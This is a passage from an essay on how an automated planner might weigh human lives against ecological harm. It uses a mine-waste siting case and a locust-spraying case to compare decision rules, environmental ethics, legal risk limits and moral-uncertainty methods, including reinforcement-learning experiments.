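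4. Cancel that result if the site is worse by more than the earlier veto thresholds of 0.1 expected deaths or 1,000 hectare-years.

The quarry outranks both other sites. It is clearly better than the village site on deaths and ties with it on hectare-years, while against the valley it ties on deaths and is clearly better on hectare-years. The valley would outrank the other two because of its safety, but its ecological loss is large enough to trigger the veto.

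The veto distinguishes this method from the weighted sum. Suppose the company offers to restore a drained marsh, gaining 1,100 hectare-years, if it may build above the village. At 2,100 hectare-years per death, roughly Weidema's original central rate, the offer changes the weighted sum's choice from the quarry to the village site. Under the outranking method, the restored marsh cannot cancel the extra danger, so the village site still doesn't outrank the quarry. The quarry no longer outranks the village site either, so people have to choose between them. But the outranking method can miss small risks that add up. A company that treated a difference of 0.05 expected deaths as a tie in each of a hundred decisions could accept five expected deaths without counting them.

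| Rule | Site chosen | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 1,000 hectare-years per death | Above the village | A rate above about 1,333 |
| Lexical priority for human life | Wetland valley | More than 0.05 expected deaths in the valley |
| Limits, then the same weighted sum | Old quarry | A cap of 1 in 10,000, which would readmit the village site |
| Outranking | Old quarry | No allowance for ties, which would leave the quarry and the valley unranked |

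### Tiny risks and enormous forests

Lexical priority is far more extreme than what most people mean by "people come first". If a haul road can either cross the only habitat of a flightless beetle or go around it, and the detour adds a 1 in 10 million chance that a driver will die, lexical priority requires building the road through the habitat. It would also require building the road through an ancient forest, unless the carbon released by felling the trees, or some other side effect, would kill more people than the detour.

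Under lexical priority for human life, ecological loss would hardly ever affect the choice, because two options almost never have exactly the same number of expected deaths. A designer could round very small risks down to zero, so that more options tie and the robot can choose between them by ecological loss. But over many such choices, the ignored risks add up to real deaths that the calculation leaves out. Rounding also means that the designer has accepted some risk to people for nature's sake, which lexical priority was supposed to forbid.

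The weighted sum fails at the other extreme. At 1,000 hectare-years per death, the certain deaths of all 200 villagers count as much as losing a 4,000-hectare marsh for 50 years. If the marsh were any larger, the planner would let the village drown to save it. Raising the rate to a million hectare-years per death raises that threshold to 4 million hectares, about the area of Switzerland, but there is a threshold at any finite rate.

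Someone who accepts the sum can answer that losing a marsh the size of Switzerland would be a catastrophe, and that it would kill people anyway. This answer is reasonable for very large losses, but not for the 4,000-hectare marsh. Another possible fix is to count each extra hectare for less, so that the total never passes a ceiling. But once the damage is near the ceiling, destroying the rest of a continent's forests would add almost nothing.

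Limits avoid both extremes, but they treat nearly identical risks differently. Under a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000, a risk of 1 in 99,000 is forbidden and one of 1 in 101,000 is allowed, although no villager could tell the difference. A cap on each person's risk also doesn't limit how many people bear it. If a million people each face a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, all of them are under the cap, but about five of them die every year.

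### Taylor's priority principles and Naess's vital needs

Philosophers who give nature moral standing have mostly avoided a single formula. Paul Taylor held that all organisms have equal worth, but he still needed rules for conflicts between people and other organisms, and his 1986 book *Respect for Nature* gives five. They depend on whether an interest is basic, meaning roughly that a living thing must satisfy it to survive and stay healthy.

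1. **Self-defence.** People may kill organisms that endanger their lives or health if nothing less harmful would protect them.
2. **Proportionality.** The basic interests of wild animals and plants come before non-basic human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature, such as a taste for ivory.
3. **Minimum wrong.** People may pursue other non-basic interests, such as building a library or a railway, if even those who respect nature would refuse to give them up. They must do it in the way that harms the fewest living things.
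4. **Distributive justice.** Where both sides have basic interests at stake and the other organisms are harmless, each side should get a fair share. People need not sacrifice themselves.
5. **Restitutive justice.** People who harm harmless organisms owe something in return, such as restored habitat.

Under these principles, it matters what the metal is for. Mining gold for jewellery would be hard to justify under the proportionality test. Mining copper for power lines might be allowed under minimum wrong, but the company would then have to find the least harmful site and restore habitat elsewhere. The villagers' lives are a basic interest, so Taylor would not ask them to accept a dangerous dam to protect the marsh. Not digging the mine would keep both the villagers and the marsh out of danger, but a planner that only compares sites leaves out that option.

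A family that clears a field to feed itself has a much easier case. Its interest is basic, so it may farm, though it should leave other species some of the land. If locusts would otherwise starve the district, killing them looks like self-defence. The bees are harmless, so the drones would have to spray at a dose and time of day that spare as many bees as possible. Taylor's principles are less helpful when the swarm has only a one-in-five chance of arriving, because they address conflicts between interests but not how to account for probability.

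Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement, proposed a shorter rule. Under the platform he wrote with George Sessions, humans have no right to reduce the richness and diversity of life "except to satisfy vital needs". The rule protects variety more than individual organisms, so pulling up a common weed does not require a vital need.

Subsistence farming clearly falls within the exception. Mining is harder to judge, because almost any metal is vital to somebody. A copper pipe may bring a town its drinking water, and a miner may have no other way to feed her children. It seems reasonable to ask whether the need could be met without this particular mine, by recycling copper or by paying the miner for other work. Naess left "vital" vague on purpose, since needs vary with climate and society. He thought some Arctic peoples now needed snowmobiles, for example. The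 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection that the platform is too vague to settle actual conflicts. The platform gives value both to rabbits that damage an ecosystem and to the diversity they reduce, but doesn't specify whether to cull the rabbits.

### Rolston's case for sometimes saving nature first

Taylor and Naess both let people feed themselves at nature's expense. Holmes Rolston, whose argument about butterfly collectors appeared earlier, thought that there were exceptions. Rolston (1996), in *Feeding People versus Saving Nature*, argued from eight conditions:

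1. People show that they value many things above feeding the hungry, such as Christmas presents, college educations and concerts.
2. Rich countries protect what they value by keeping poor people out.
3. Wealth is unjustly distributed, and those who have it refuse to redistribute it.
4. They also refuse to give away enough of the wealth that they hold justly.
5. One fifth of the world consumes four fifths of what the world produces, and the other four fifths get by on the rest.
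6. Birth rates keep rising, so that feeding people leads to more poor people and no lasting fall in poverty.
7. Existing farmland produces little, and the wild land that people would clear is likely to produce little too.
8. Significant natural values are at stake, including the extinction of species.

Rolston concluded that if all these conditions hold, people ought sometimes to save nature instead of feeding the hungry first. He presented this as a weighing of human and natural values rather than a strict deduction, and allowed that many of the conditions could be alternatives. The first two conditions are meant to show that nobody really believes in feeding people before everything else. Most of the others are meant to show that clearing wild land wouldn't cure hunger, and only the last gives a reason to protect nature.

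Rolston's hardest example was the black rhinoceros. Its numbers in Africa had fallen from 65,000 to 2,500 in 20 years, mainly because of poaching, and Zimbabwe had killed more than 150 poachers under a shoot-to-kill policy. Rolston defended the policy, "even if this costs human lives". He thought that poor people who break no law had a serious but not absolute right to subsistence. In his view, they could go on living in a reserve in traditional ways, or move elsewhere, but they could not clear the reserve to save themselves from hunger. He compared this limit to zoning, which restricts what landowners everywhere may build.

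According to Ned Hettinger's outline *Rolston Feeding People versus Saving Nature*, Rolston answers the objection that governments shouldn't choose policies that let people die by arguing that they already do. Raising the American speed limit from 55 to 65 miles an hour caused about 400 more deaths a year, and most people accepted it. This is a good argument against giving human life absolute (lexical) priority, but it gives little support to any particular trade of human lives for environmental protection, because drivers share the benefit of faster roads while a hungry farmer gets little from a rhino.

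In *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, Attfield (1998) attacked the first condition. He argued that Christmas spending shows how people behave, but that they may be wrong to behave that way. Environmentalists in particular can't treat existing habits as a moral guide, because they want to change so many of them. Attfield still agreed that feeding people cannot always come first.

Attfield also thought real conflicts would be rare. Development, in his sense, has to satisfy human needs sustainably, and farming that ruins an ecosystem usually fails as a result. Rolston had warned that people already captured 40% of plant growth on land and might capture 80% if population and demand doubled. Attfield replied, following Mark Sagoff, that the 40% included all plant growth on land people had altered, and that direct human use was nearer 5%. He cited the Akamba of Kenya, whose land became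 greener and more productive while their population grew.

Rolston had called some population growth a cancer, and a couple's tenth child a tragedy. Attfield pointed out that if some of her siblings died, the tenth child would no longer be over the threshold, even if her own life hadn't changed, so her value can't depend on how many siblings she has. He also feared that people who thought of the poor as a cancer would stop wanting to help them.

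The two agreed more about what to do than their language suggests. Attfield would keep most reserves and protect the last habitat of a species. He would let starving people settle other wild land if they could live there sustainably, unless their needs could be met elsewhere and probably would be. His answer to whether nature should ever come first was a "heavily conditional 'yes'".

Rolston (1998), in *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics*, answered Attfield with the example of Chitwan National Park, a refuge for tigers and rhinos in the Nepalese lowlands. After a campaign against malarial mosquitoes, the population there rose from 36,000 in 1950 to 8.6 million in 1991, half of them desperately poor. Soldiers kept people from living or grazing cattle in the park, but villagers could cut thatch there for a few days a year, and their committees received 30% of the park's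 income. Rolston argued that if Nepal waited for Attfield's better policies, the tigers would be gone before the policies worked. He put the tigers first, but also sent $5,000 to a nearby hospital.

Rolston was more critical of a rule from a 1992 World Health Organization commission, which made human survival a "first-order principle" and respect for nature a second-order one. He called the rule humane but thought that following it would leave no tigers or rhinos. It is milder than full lexical priority because it covers survival needs and not every small risk, but it would still open the park to anyone who could show that they were starving.

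Events since then support parts of both positions. Nepal counted 355 tigers in 2022, nearly three times as many as in 2009, while poverty there fell a great deal. So the conflict was less hopeless than Rolston feared. But soldiers still guarded the park and the recovering tigers killed dozens of people, so the conflict didn't disappear as Attfield had hoped it would.

Andrew Brennan objected that Rolston had neglected the international forces that make people poor, and would fence off wild places while hungry people died outside. Ramachandra Guha, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, called Western conservationists "green missionaries" who help dispossess the poor. Rolston replied that he had condemned unequal wealth himself and wanted to tax the rich to feed the hungry. But in his third and fourth conditions, he still counts the refusal of the rich to share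 as part of a case for restricting the poor. A mining company could misuse the argument in the same way, by refusing to pay for a safer dam and then treating the danger to the village as a fact the planner has to work around.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Zimbabwe's guards killed poachers, whereas someone who buys concert tickets instead of feeding a stranger only fails to save a life. Many people think this difference matters. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to rescue five people may leave one other person unrescued, but she may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies either way.

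James Rachels disagreed. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. The second man seems no better than the first. This shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is. Both men want the child dead and could save him without anyone else dying, which isn't true of Foot's driver.

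In the earlier locust example, poisoned workers lost 120 life-years if the drones sprayed, and hungry children lost 210 if they left the swarm alone. If a system counted life-years lost through its own actions double, spraying would count as a loss of 240, and the drones would stay on the ground. Someone who thinks killing is forbidden, rather than just worse than letting people die, would use a limit instead of a multiplier.

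Either way, the designer has to define what counts as causing harm. If a locust-control agency has promised to protect the fields and farmers have put away their own sprayers, the agency's failure to act looks much more like causing harm than a stranger's would. Soldiers who keep hungry people off fertile parkland are also hard to classify. They stop people from feeding themselves, which is more than failing to help but less than starving them.

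Who benefits also matters. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Exposing families to some insecticide could pass this test if they eat the crop that the drones protect, but exposing migrant workers who spray a harvest for export might not. For the mine to pass, the villagers below the dam would need to gain something substantial from it, and a weighted sum doesn't show whether they do.

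Consent could justify a higher risk than a company may otherwise impose, but a vote can pass without everyone's consent. If 180 villagers accept the dam in return for a clinic and 20 refuse, the 20 still live under the dam. A cap on individual risk protects them however the others vote. Children born later and the marsh's frogs cannot consent, so much of the loss falls on those who have no say in a bargain between the company and today's villagers.

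### Limits that the law already sets

Regulators have set limits of this kind for decades. In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the highest yearly risk of death that industry should normally impose at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The Dutch limit for homes near installations that handle dangerous substances is 1 in a million. If these limits applied to tailings dams, the dam above the village, with a risk of 1 in 50,000, would meet the British limit for the public but not the Dutch one.

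A planner can apply Brazil's limit without such a figure. After the Brumadinho tailings dam collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, Brazil prohibited new mining dams wherever a failure would hit a community before the authorities could step in. A planner that obeyed this law would reject the village site before weighing lives against environmental harm.

The European Union's Habitats Directive limits damage to nature but allows exceptions, which are stricter for some sites. A project that would damage a protected site may go ahead only if there is no alternative, there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the government compensates for the damage. Those reasons can normally be social or economic. If the site has a priority habitat or species, they must concern human health, public safety or major benefits to the environment, unless the government first obtains the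 European Commission's opinion on some other reason.

This gives people's safety a special status without giving it lexical priority. In 1991, under an older law on birds, the European Court of Justice let Germany strengthen sea dykes in a protected area to prevent flooding, but held that economic and recreational needs could not justify damaging the area. At the mine, the company couldn't use the village to justify burying a protected marsh, because the quarry is an alternative, and leaving the ore in the ground may be another.

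The United States began with a stricter rule. In 1978 its Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save the snail darter, a small fish, because the Endangered Species Act made no exception for cost. Congress then created a committee, known as the "God Squad", that can exempt projects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at least five members must agree that there is no reasonable alternative, that the benefits "clearly outweigh" those of any course that would conserve the species, and that the project is of regional or national significance. The Act also excuses anyone who kills a protected animal honestly believing it was about to injure someone, much as Taylor's self-defence principle would.

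The Endangered Species Committee granted exemptions in 1979 and 1992 and none in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The 1992 exemption allowed logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl, and the government withdrew it after a lawsuit. On March 31, 2026, the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Rice's whale lives in the Gulf, and government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. The government had found that, without precautions, the drilling could jeopardise the species.

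The committee made that decision under a separate clause, not by the usual comparison of benefits. The clause requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. Brown (2026) reported in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran. The meeting took about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026).

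Several groups have sued over the exemption. In June a judge dismissed an earlier challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the challenge moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The case shows the risk of adding an override to a limit. The ordinary test requires evidence and five votes, but the security clause lets one official's finding replace the weighing.

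Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights and requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species extinct or destroy ecosystems. In 2021 its Constitutional Court applied this to Los Cedros, a cloud forest where a state company and its Canadian partner held mining concessions. The forest is home to the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. The court cancelled the permits and prohibited mining there.

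The judges applied the limit once there was a serious risk of extinction and no good evidence that mining would be safe, without weighing the monkeys against the value of the copper and gold. They did not prohibit mining everywhere, and they also relied on people's rights to water and to consultation. Los Cedros shows that a court will enforce a limit for nature against a company's profits, but not how the same court would treat a mine that people needed to survive.

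### The safe minimum standard

Economists have their own limit for losses that might be permanent. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed that society keep every renewable resource above the level at which its decline becomes irreversible. Richard Bishop later gave this "safe minimum standard" its usual form for species, which is that society should preserve enough of the population and habitat for the species to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably large.

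Suppose a frog that lives only in the valley needs 12 of the wetland's 40 hectares. The planner would treat those 12 hectares as off limits and could apply a weighted sum to the other 28. In the farming district, the drones could leave enough land unsprayed for a rare bee to survive and spray the rest as usual. The standard permits a good deal of ecological loss, which a total ban on damage would not. But unlike the weighted sum, it does not allow an extinction for the sake of a slightly cheaper dam, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to breach it.

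Bishop first used game theory to defend the standard as the choice that minimises the worst possible loss. He and Richard Ready later showed that this defence fails. If the worst case is a disease that only a chemical from the lost species could have cured, minimising the worst loss means preserving the species. But if the disease is certain and the only question is whether the species contains a cure, the worst case is paying to preserve the species and finding no cure, so minimising the worst loss means allowing development. The standard therefore needs a moral argument, such as a duty to later generations or to the species itself.

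The rule also depends on what counts as "unacceptably large." If protecting the frog takes money, a company can be required to pay up to a published share of the mine's profits. If it puts the village in greater danger, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. A designer could put the cap on individual risk first, so that the frog's 12 hectares stay protected unless every remaining site would expose somebody to a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. Someone who shares Rolston's view of extinction would reverse that order, and the machine would then need a person's decision before using either site.

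## Acting when the facts or the weights are in doubt

Every rule for choosing a site needs numbers that nobody at the mine knows for certain. Some of the doubt is about facts, such as whether the dam will fail or a stripped marsh will recover. The rest is moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what matters and how much. An engineer could know the dam's exact chance of failure and still not know whether losing a species is bad in itself. Bykvist (2013), in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, gives the example of someone who thinks that human and animal lives are both valuable but isn't sure how they compare.

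Expected deaths already allow for doubt about whether the dam will fail. The same averaging works when the probability itself is in dispute. Suppose two equally credible teams of engineers put the dam's chance of failure at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, much higher than the 1 in 1,000 used so far, even though that figure looks like a fair compromise. With 200 people below the dam, the average gives about 1 expected death instead of 0.2.

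Philosophers disagree about whether moral doubt should be averaged in the same way as factual doubt. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they happen to believe. That is little help to a programmer, who has no way to look up which theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue for treating both kinds of doubt alike, partly because people often can't tell them apart. They imagine a woman who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if the answer determined whether she should eat chicken.

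### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. Their rule is to pick the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across moral views, weighted by credence, the degree of belief in each view:

expected choiceworthiness = sum of (credence in a view × the option's choiceworthiness on that view)

The table applies the rule to two of the mine's sites. It shows losses, so a lower total is better. One human death counts as 1 on every view. The third view treats 1,000 hectare-years of damage as equal to one death. The second gives the damage a tenth of that weight, to account for the harm to animals.

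| What matters for its own sake | Credence | Dam above the village | Waste in the wetland valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 60% | 0.20 | 0 |
| All sentient beings | 35% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Species and ecosystems too | 5% | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| **Expected loss** | | **0.21** | **0.17** |

The planner chooses the valley. It would have chosen the same if it had followed only the view with the highest credence, but that simpler rule has two faults. First, its result depends on how the views are divided. If the people-only view were split into one version that counts deaths and another that counts life-years, each with 30% credence, the second view in the table would have the highest credence, even though nobody had changed their mind about the marsh.

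The simpler rule also doesn't allow hedging. Suppose the planner gives equal credence to the first and third views, and the old quarry is available. The quarry's loss is 0.05 on the first view and 0.35 on the third. Its average loss is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the village site and 1 for the valley. Neither view ranks the quarry first, yet it looks like the sensible choice. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with a person who is unsure whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. One of her options is slightly wrong whether or not it matters, and each of the others is extremely wrong if her guess about it is mistaken.

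### When a 5% view decides

If the third view treated 100 hectare-years, not 1,000, as equal to a death, its losses would rise to 1.2 for the village site and 20 for the valley. The expected losses across all three views would rise to 0.25 and 1.07. The waste would then go above the village, even though the two views with the other 95% of the credence both favor the valley. The choice changes at about 710 hectare-years per death, which is close to Weidema's lowest rate, so the rate need not be extreme to change it.

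When insects are at stake, a moral view can determine the decision even if the robot gives it very little credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a view on which killing the smallest insect is as bad as killing a person. If the locust system gave that view a one-in-a-million chance of being right, poisoning 50 million locusts would count as 50 human deaths. The system would then keep its drones grounded, and children would go hungry.

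Philosophers call this swamping or fanaticism. It is hard to remove because people want a small chance of a terrible outcome to count. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this to wearing a seatbelt even though a crash is unlikely. A 5% chance that burying the marsh is a moral catastrophe may well deserve to change the decision. The one-in-a-million insect view seems different, but the formula treats both the same way.

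Absolute prohibitions cause an even worse problem. If one view makes causing an extinction infinitely wrong, any credence in that view outweighs everything finite. If another view makes it infinitely wrong to endanger villagers without their consent, both sites can come out infinitely bad, and the formula can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their rule fails in such cases, but they argue that tiny chances of infinite outcomes cause the same problem when the facts are uncertain, so a solution for factual doubt will probably work for moral doubt too.

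In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) doubts that high-stakes moral views can be dismissed in the same way as far-fetched factual claims. If a stranger promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet, the owner can refuse because she knows he is lying, but nobody knows in that way that every high-stakes moral view is false. Baker adds that any moral view has an amplified version, which ranks all options identically but treats everything as a thousand times more important. Moral philosophers mostly test theories against cases, and this method can't distinguish the two versions because they agree about every case.

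### Normalising the views

One remedy is to rescale the views so that none gains influence merely from using large numbers. The simplest version makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every view. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much power to views that sort all options into just two classes, such as permitted and forbidden. For views with no common scale, they recommend equalising the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

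normalised score = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

With only two sites, the better site on each view scores 1 and the worse one −1. The valley then wins by 95% to 5%, and increasing the marsh's importance cannot change that.

The drawback is that normalising also removes real differences in stakes. On the second view in the table, the sites differ by only 0.01, yet that view gets seven times the influence of the third, on which the choice may be a disaster. Baker gives the example of someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of what people owe the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion whose advice is to take it easy. If she gives the two views equal credence, normalising gives her as much reason to go bowling as to save lives.

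Normalised scores also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the planner has 80% credence in the people-only view and 20% in the ecosystem view, which treats the loss of 1,000 hectare-years as equal to one death. With two sites, it picks the valley. Then someone adds a third option, dumping the waste in a river, which would cause 50 expected deaths and destroy 5,000 hectare-years. Both views rank this option last by so much that the range from best to worst becomes nearly the same in each. The ecosystem view's larger gap between the first two sites then again outweighs the people-only view's higher credence, and the planner picks the site above the village. A company could therefore change the result by adding options that nobody would choose.

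### Bargaining and the moral parliament

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral views as parties to a negotiation. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, adjusted for credence. For two views, the planner picks the option with the largest value of:

(gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2)

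Each gain is the improvement over a "disagreement point", the outcome if no bargain is struck. Suppose each view's disagreement point is its worst site, which is the village site on the people-only view and the valley on the ecosystem view. The village site and the valley each have a gain of zero on one view, so their products are zero. The quarry gains 0.15 on one view and 1.65 on the other, so it has the largest product when credence is evenly split. If every loss on the ecosystem view were a million times larger, all the products would grow by the same factor and the quarry would still win.

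The full model also allows lotteries. At 95% credence in the people-only view, it assigns an 80% chance to the valley and a 20% chance to the quarry.

The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the disagreement point, the fallback if bargaining fails, and no fact about the moral views determines what it would be. If the fallback is to leave the ore in the ground, no site is better on either view, because the losses counted here leave out the metal's benefits, so the planner would never approve a mine. The answer can also change depending on whether the bargaining covers one decision or many together. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and they have since called the comparison an open question.

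A moral parliament adds voting by delegates who represent different moral views. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea, and Newberry and Ord developed it more fully. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the ecosystem view in the table would have five seats out of a hundred. Delegates can trade votes across issues or propose compromises before they vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The five ecosystem delegates might give way on several ordinary drainage ditches in return for votes on the quarry, a trade that would be impossible if each decision were made separately.

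If the delegates fail to make a deal, the village site has a 5% chance of winning the draw. Villagers could reasonably object to living below a dam because of a lottery among moral theories. The lottery does keep minority views from always losing, but a parliament can also rank the sites inconsistently, with the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. A programmer would also have to decide, among other things, who may propose options and what the delegates may trade.

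Some decisions don't need the lottery because the resource can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a bargaining approach for donors who want to split their money among causes in proportion to their credence. A mining company could divide a restoration budget this way, but not the decision whether to build a dam above a village.

Makins instead proposes changing the inputs. The decision-maker asks how much she would want an option if a view were true, not how much value the view assigns to it. Someone could then grant that insects might matter as much as people and still not want to let children starve for that reason. This stops the swamping, but Makins intends these desires to reflect self-interest as well as morality. That may suit a person deciding what to do with lottery winnings, but at the mine it would make the company's wish for a cheap site part of the moral calculation.

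### Moral uncertainty in machines

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, because moral philosophers disagree so widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman credit him with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but note that he offered no concrete algorithms or experiments. They supplied both, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

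Ecoffet and Lehman's program moved around a small grid in versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the program diverts it towards someone else. The program split its credence between a utilitarian theory, in which all harm counted, and a deontological theory, in which only harm the program caused counted. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways of combining the theories. In "Nash voting", a sub-agent for each theory learned to spend a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. "Variance voting" normalised each theory's scores over all the situations the program might meet.

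In the simplest version, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, regardless of how many people were on the track, because both sub-agents used their whole voting budgets every time. When there were two trolleys in a row and the number of people threatened by the second was uncertain, the program sometimes saved votes for later, and the number of people began to affect its choice. Variance voting responded to the number from the start. These results partly answer Baker's complaint. A planner that normalised over all of a mine's decisions together, instead of one at a time, could give the ecosystem view more influence over decisions about a rare marsh than about a ditch.

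In a second version, the program could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or compromise by diverting it towards two people. The deontological theory treated pushing the man as four times as bad as diverting the trolley. With variance voting, the program chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, but with Nash voting it never did, apart from minor training errors.

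Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people. Neither theory favoured this action, but its presence often changed the program's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, much as the river changed the choice of site. Nash voting did not have this problem, but its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that no method has every desirable property, so a designer has to choose the method whose flaws matter least in a given setting.

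The experiments also showed that designers can change the credence in each theory without retraining the program, which would help a planner whose owners consult the public after building it. But the researchers wrote the theories' scores themselves in a short table, there was no uncertainty about who would be hurt, and neither theory gave any weight to nature.

Later researchers have worked on both the inputs and the structure. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) represents moral disagreement as a small number of groups with distinct preferences, which software can estimate from people's choices. These estimates replace credences invented by a designer, though a group's size measures a view's popularity rather than its likelihood of being right. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) aims to make a learning system act on moral reasons.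 *Moral Uncertainty*, an entry in the textbook AI Safety Book, suggests that AI systems could simulate a moral parliament of important views or stakeholders.

### From impossibility theorems to uncertain objectives

Peter Eckersley reached a similar conclusion from mathematics. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of such outcomes can satisfy certain sets of attractive principles. One of his theorems works roughly like this:

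1. Take a population of very happy people. Making all of them happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If enough people are added, an equal population of the same size, in which everyone is only slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone's welfare a little more, to a level that is still very low, makes things better.
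4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

Together, the first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. The objective could leave some pairs unranked, in which case at least two comparisons in the circle must be uncertain. Alternatively, it could assign probabilities to which outcome is better. Eckersley proved that with *n* comparisons in a circle, at least one must then have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong, which is at least 25% for the four steps above.

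These theorems apply fairly directly to animals if animals have welfare, because burying a marsh or sparing a swarm changes how many animals will exist. A planner might have to compare a few contented herons with millions of insects whose lives are barely good. But the principle about equality seems less compelling across species than among people, so there may be less of a paradox.

Weighing human deaths against ecosystems is a different problem. Eckersley only conjectures that similar theorems exist for other competing goals. Conflict between two goals is not enough, because a weighted sum ranks all of the mine's sites without contradiction. But it is possible to construct a circle from principles that many people might accept:

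1. A 1 in 10 million chance of one death is better than losing an ancient forest.
2. Whatever the risk, doubling it is worthwhile if that saves a sufficiently larger forest.
3. No forest is worth a death that will very probably happen.

After 23 doublings, the risk is 84%. The first two principles then favour accepting that risk for some enormous forest, but the third forbids it. The form of Eckersley's argument carries over, but with much less force, because the circle has 25 comparisons and his bound therefore requires only a 4% chance of error in one of them.

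A designer can also stay consistent by rejecting one of the principles. Someone who uses a weighted sum rejects the third, someone who gives human life lexical priority rejects the first, and someone who caps risk rejects the second at the cap. A designer who was confident about which one to reject would not need an uncertain objective. Eckersley thinks such confidence would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. That position is reasonable, but its support comes from the disagreement rather than the theorem.

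### When waiting is worth the cost

A machine that is unsure can sometimes delay a decision and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that being able to wait and learn has a value of its own when one choice is irreversible. This is often called option value, although economists also use that term for other things.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the valley's marsh contains a frog found nowhere else. Burying the marsh would lose 105 points if the frog is there and 5 if it isn't, while using the quarry would lose 30 either way. A survey would show in a year whether the frog is there, and the delay would lose 2 points.

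| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Use the quarry now | 30 |
| Bury the marsh now | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25 |
| Survey first, then choose | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 + 2 = 12 |

A planner that had to choose today would bury the marsh. Waiting is better because burying the marsh could wipe out the frog permanently, and the company can still bury it next year. The survey would be worth doing if its drawbacks came to less than 15 points. If nobody expected to learn anything, or if the frog could easily recover, the delay would do harm without any benefit. Moral doubt about what species are worth can also justify waiting, if people might come to a better view.

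Death is irreversible too, so none of this makes nature a special case. If the mine keeps filling an old dam above the village during the survey, and that dam is as risky as the proposed one, the year's delay adds 0.004 expected deaths. In the locust district, watching the wind for another day might spare the bees, but if the swarm lands first, it will destroy the harvest and some children may die. Where bees can recolonise a field from neighbouring land, spraying keeps more options open. Spraying does irreversible harm if it wipes out the last colony of a rare bee or fatally poisons a worker.

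People who care most about species may answer that extinction is more final, since it also prevents every later member from existing. Others will answer that a person who dies is gone forever, even if the human population recovers its numbers. Whether a loss can be recovered also depends on what matters for its own sake. If a marsh loses its herons and regains them in ten years, the loss was temporary for the species but permanent for each heron that died.

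## Two decisions worked through with numbers

The figures describing the two cases below are assumptions and replace those in earlier examples. The planner measures human loss in life-years and weighs ecological loss at Weidema's original central rate, under which 53 hectare-years count as much as one life-year.

### Mine waste: a dam or a valley

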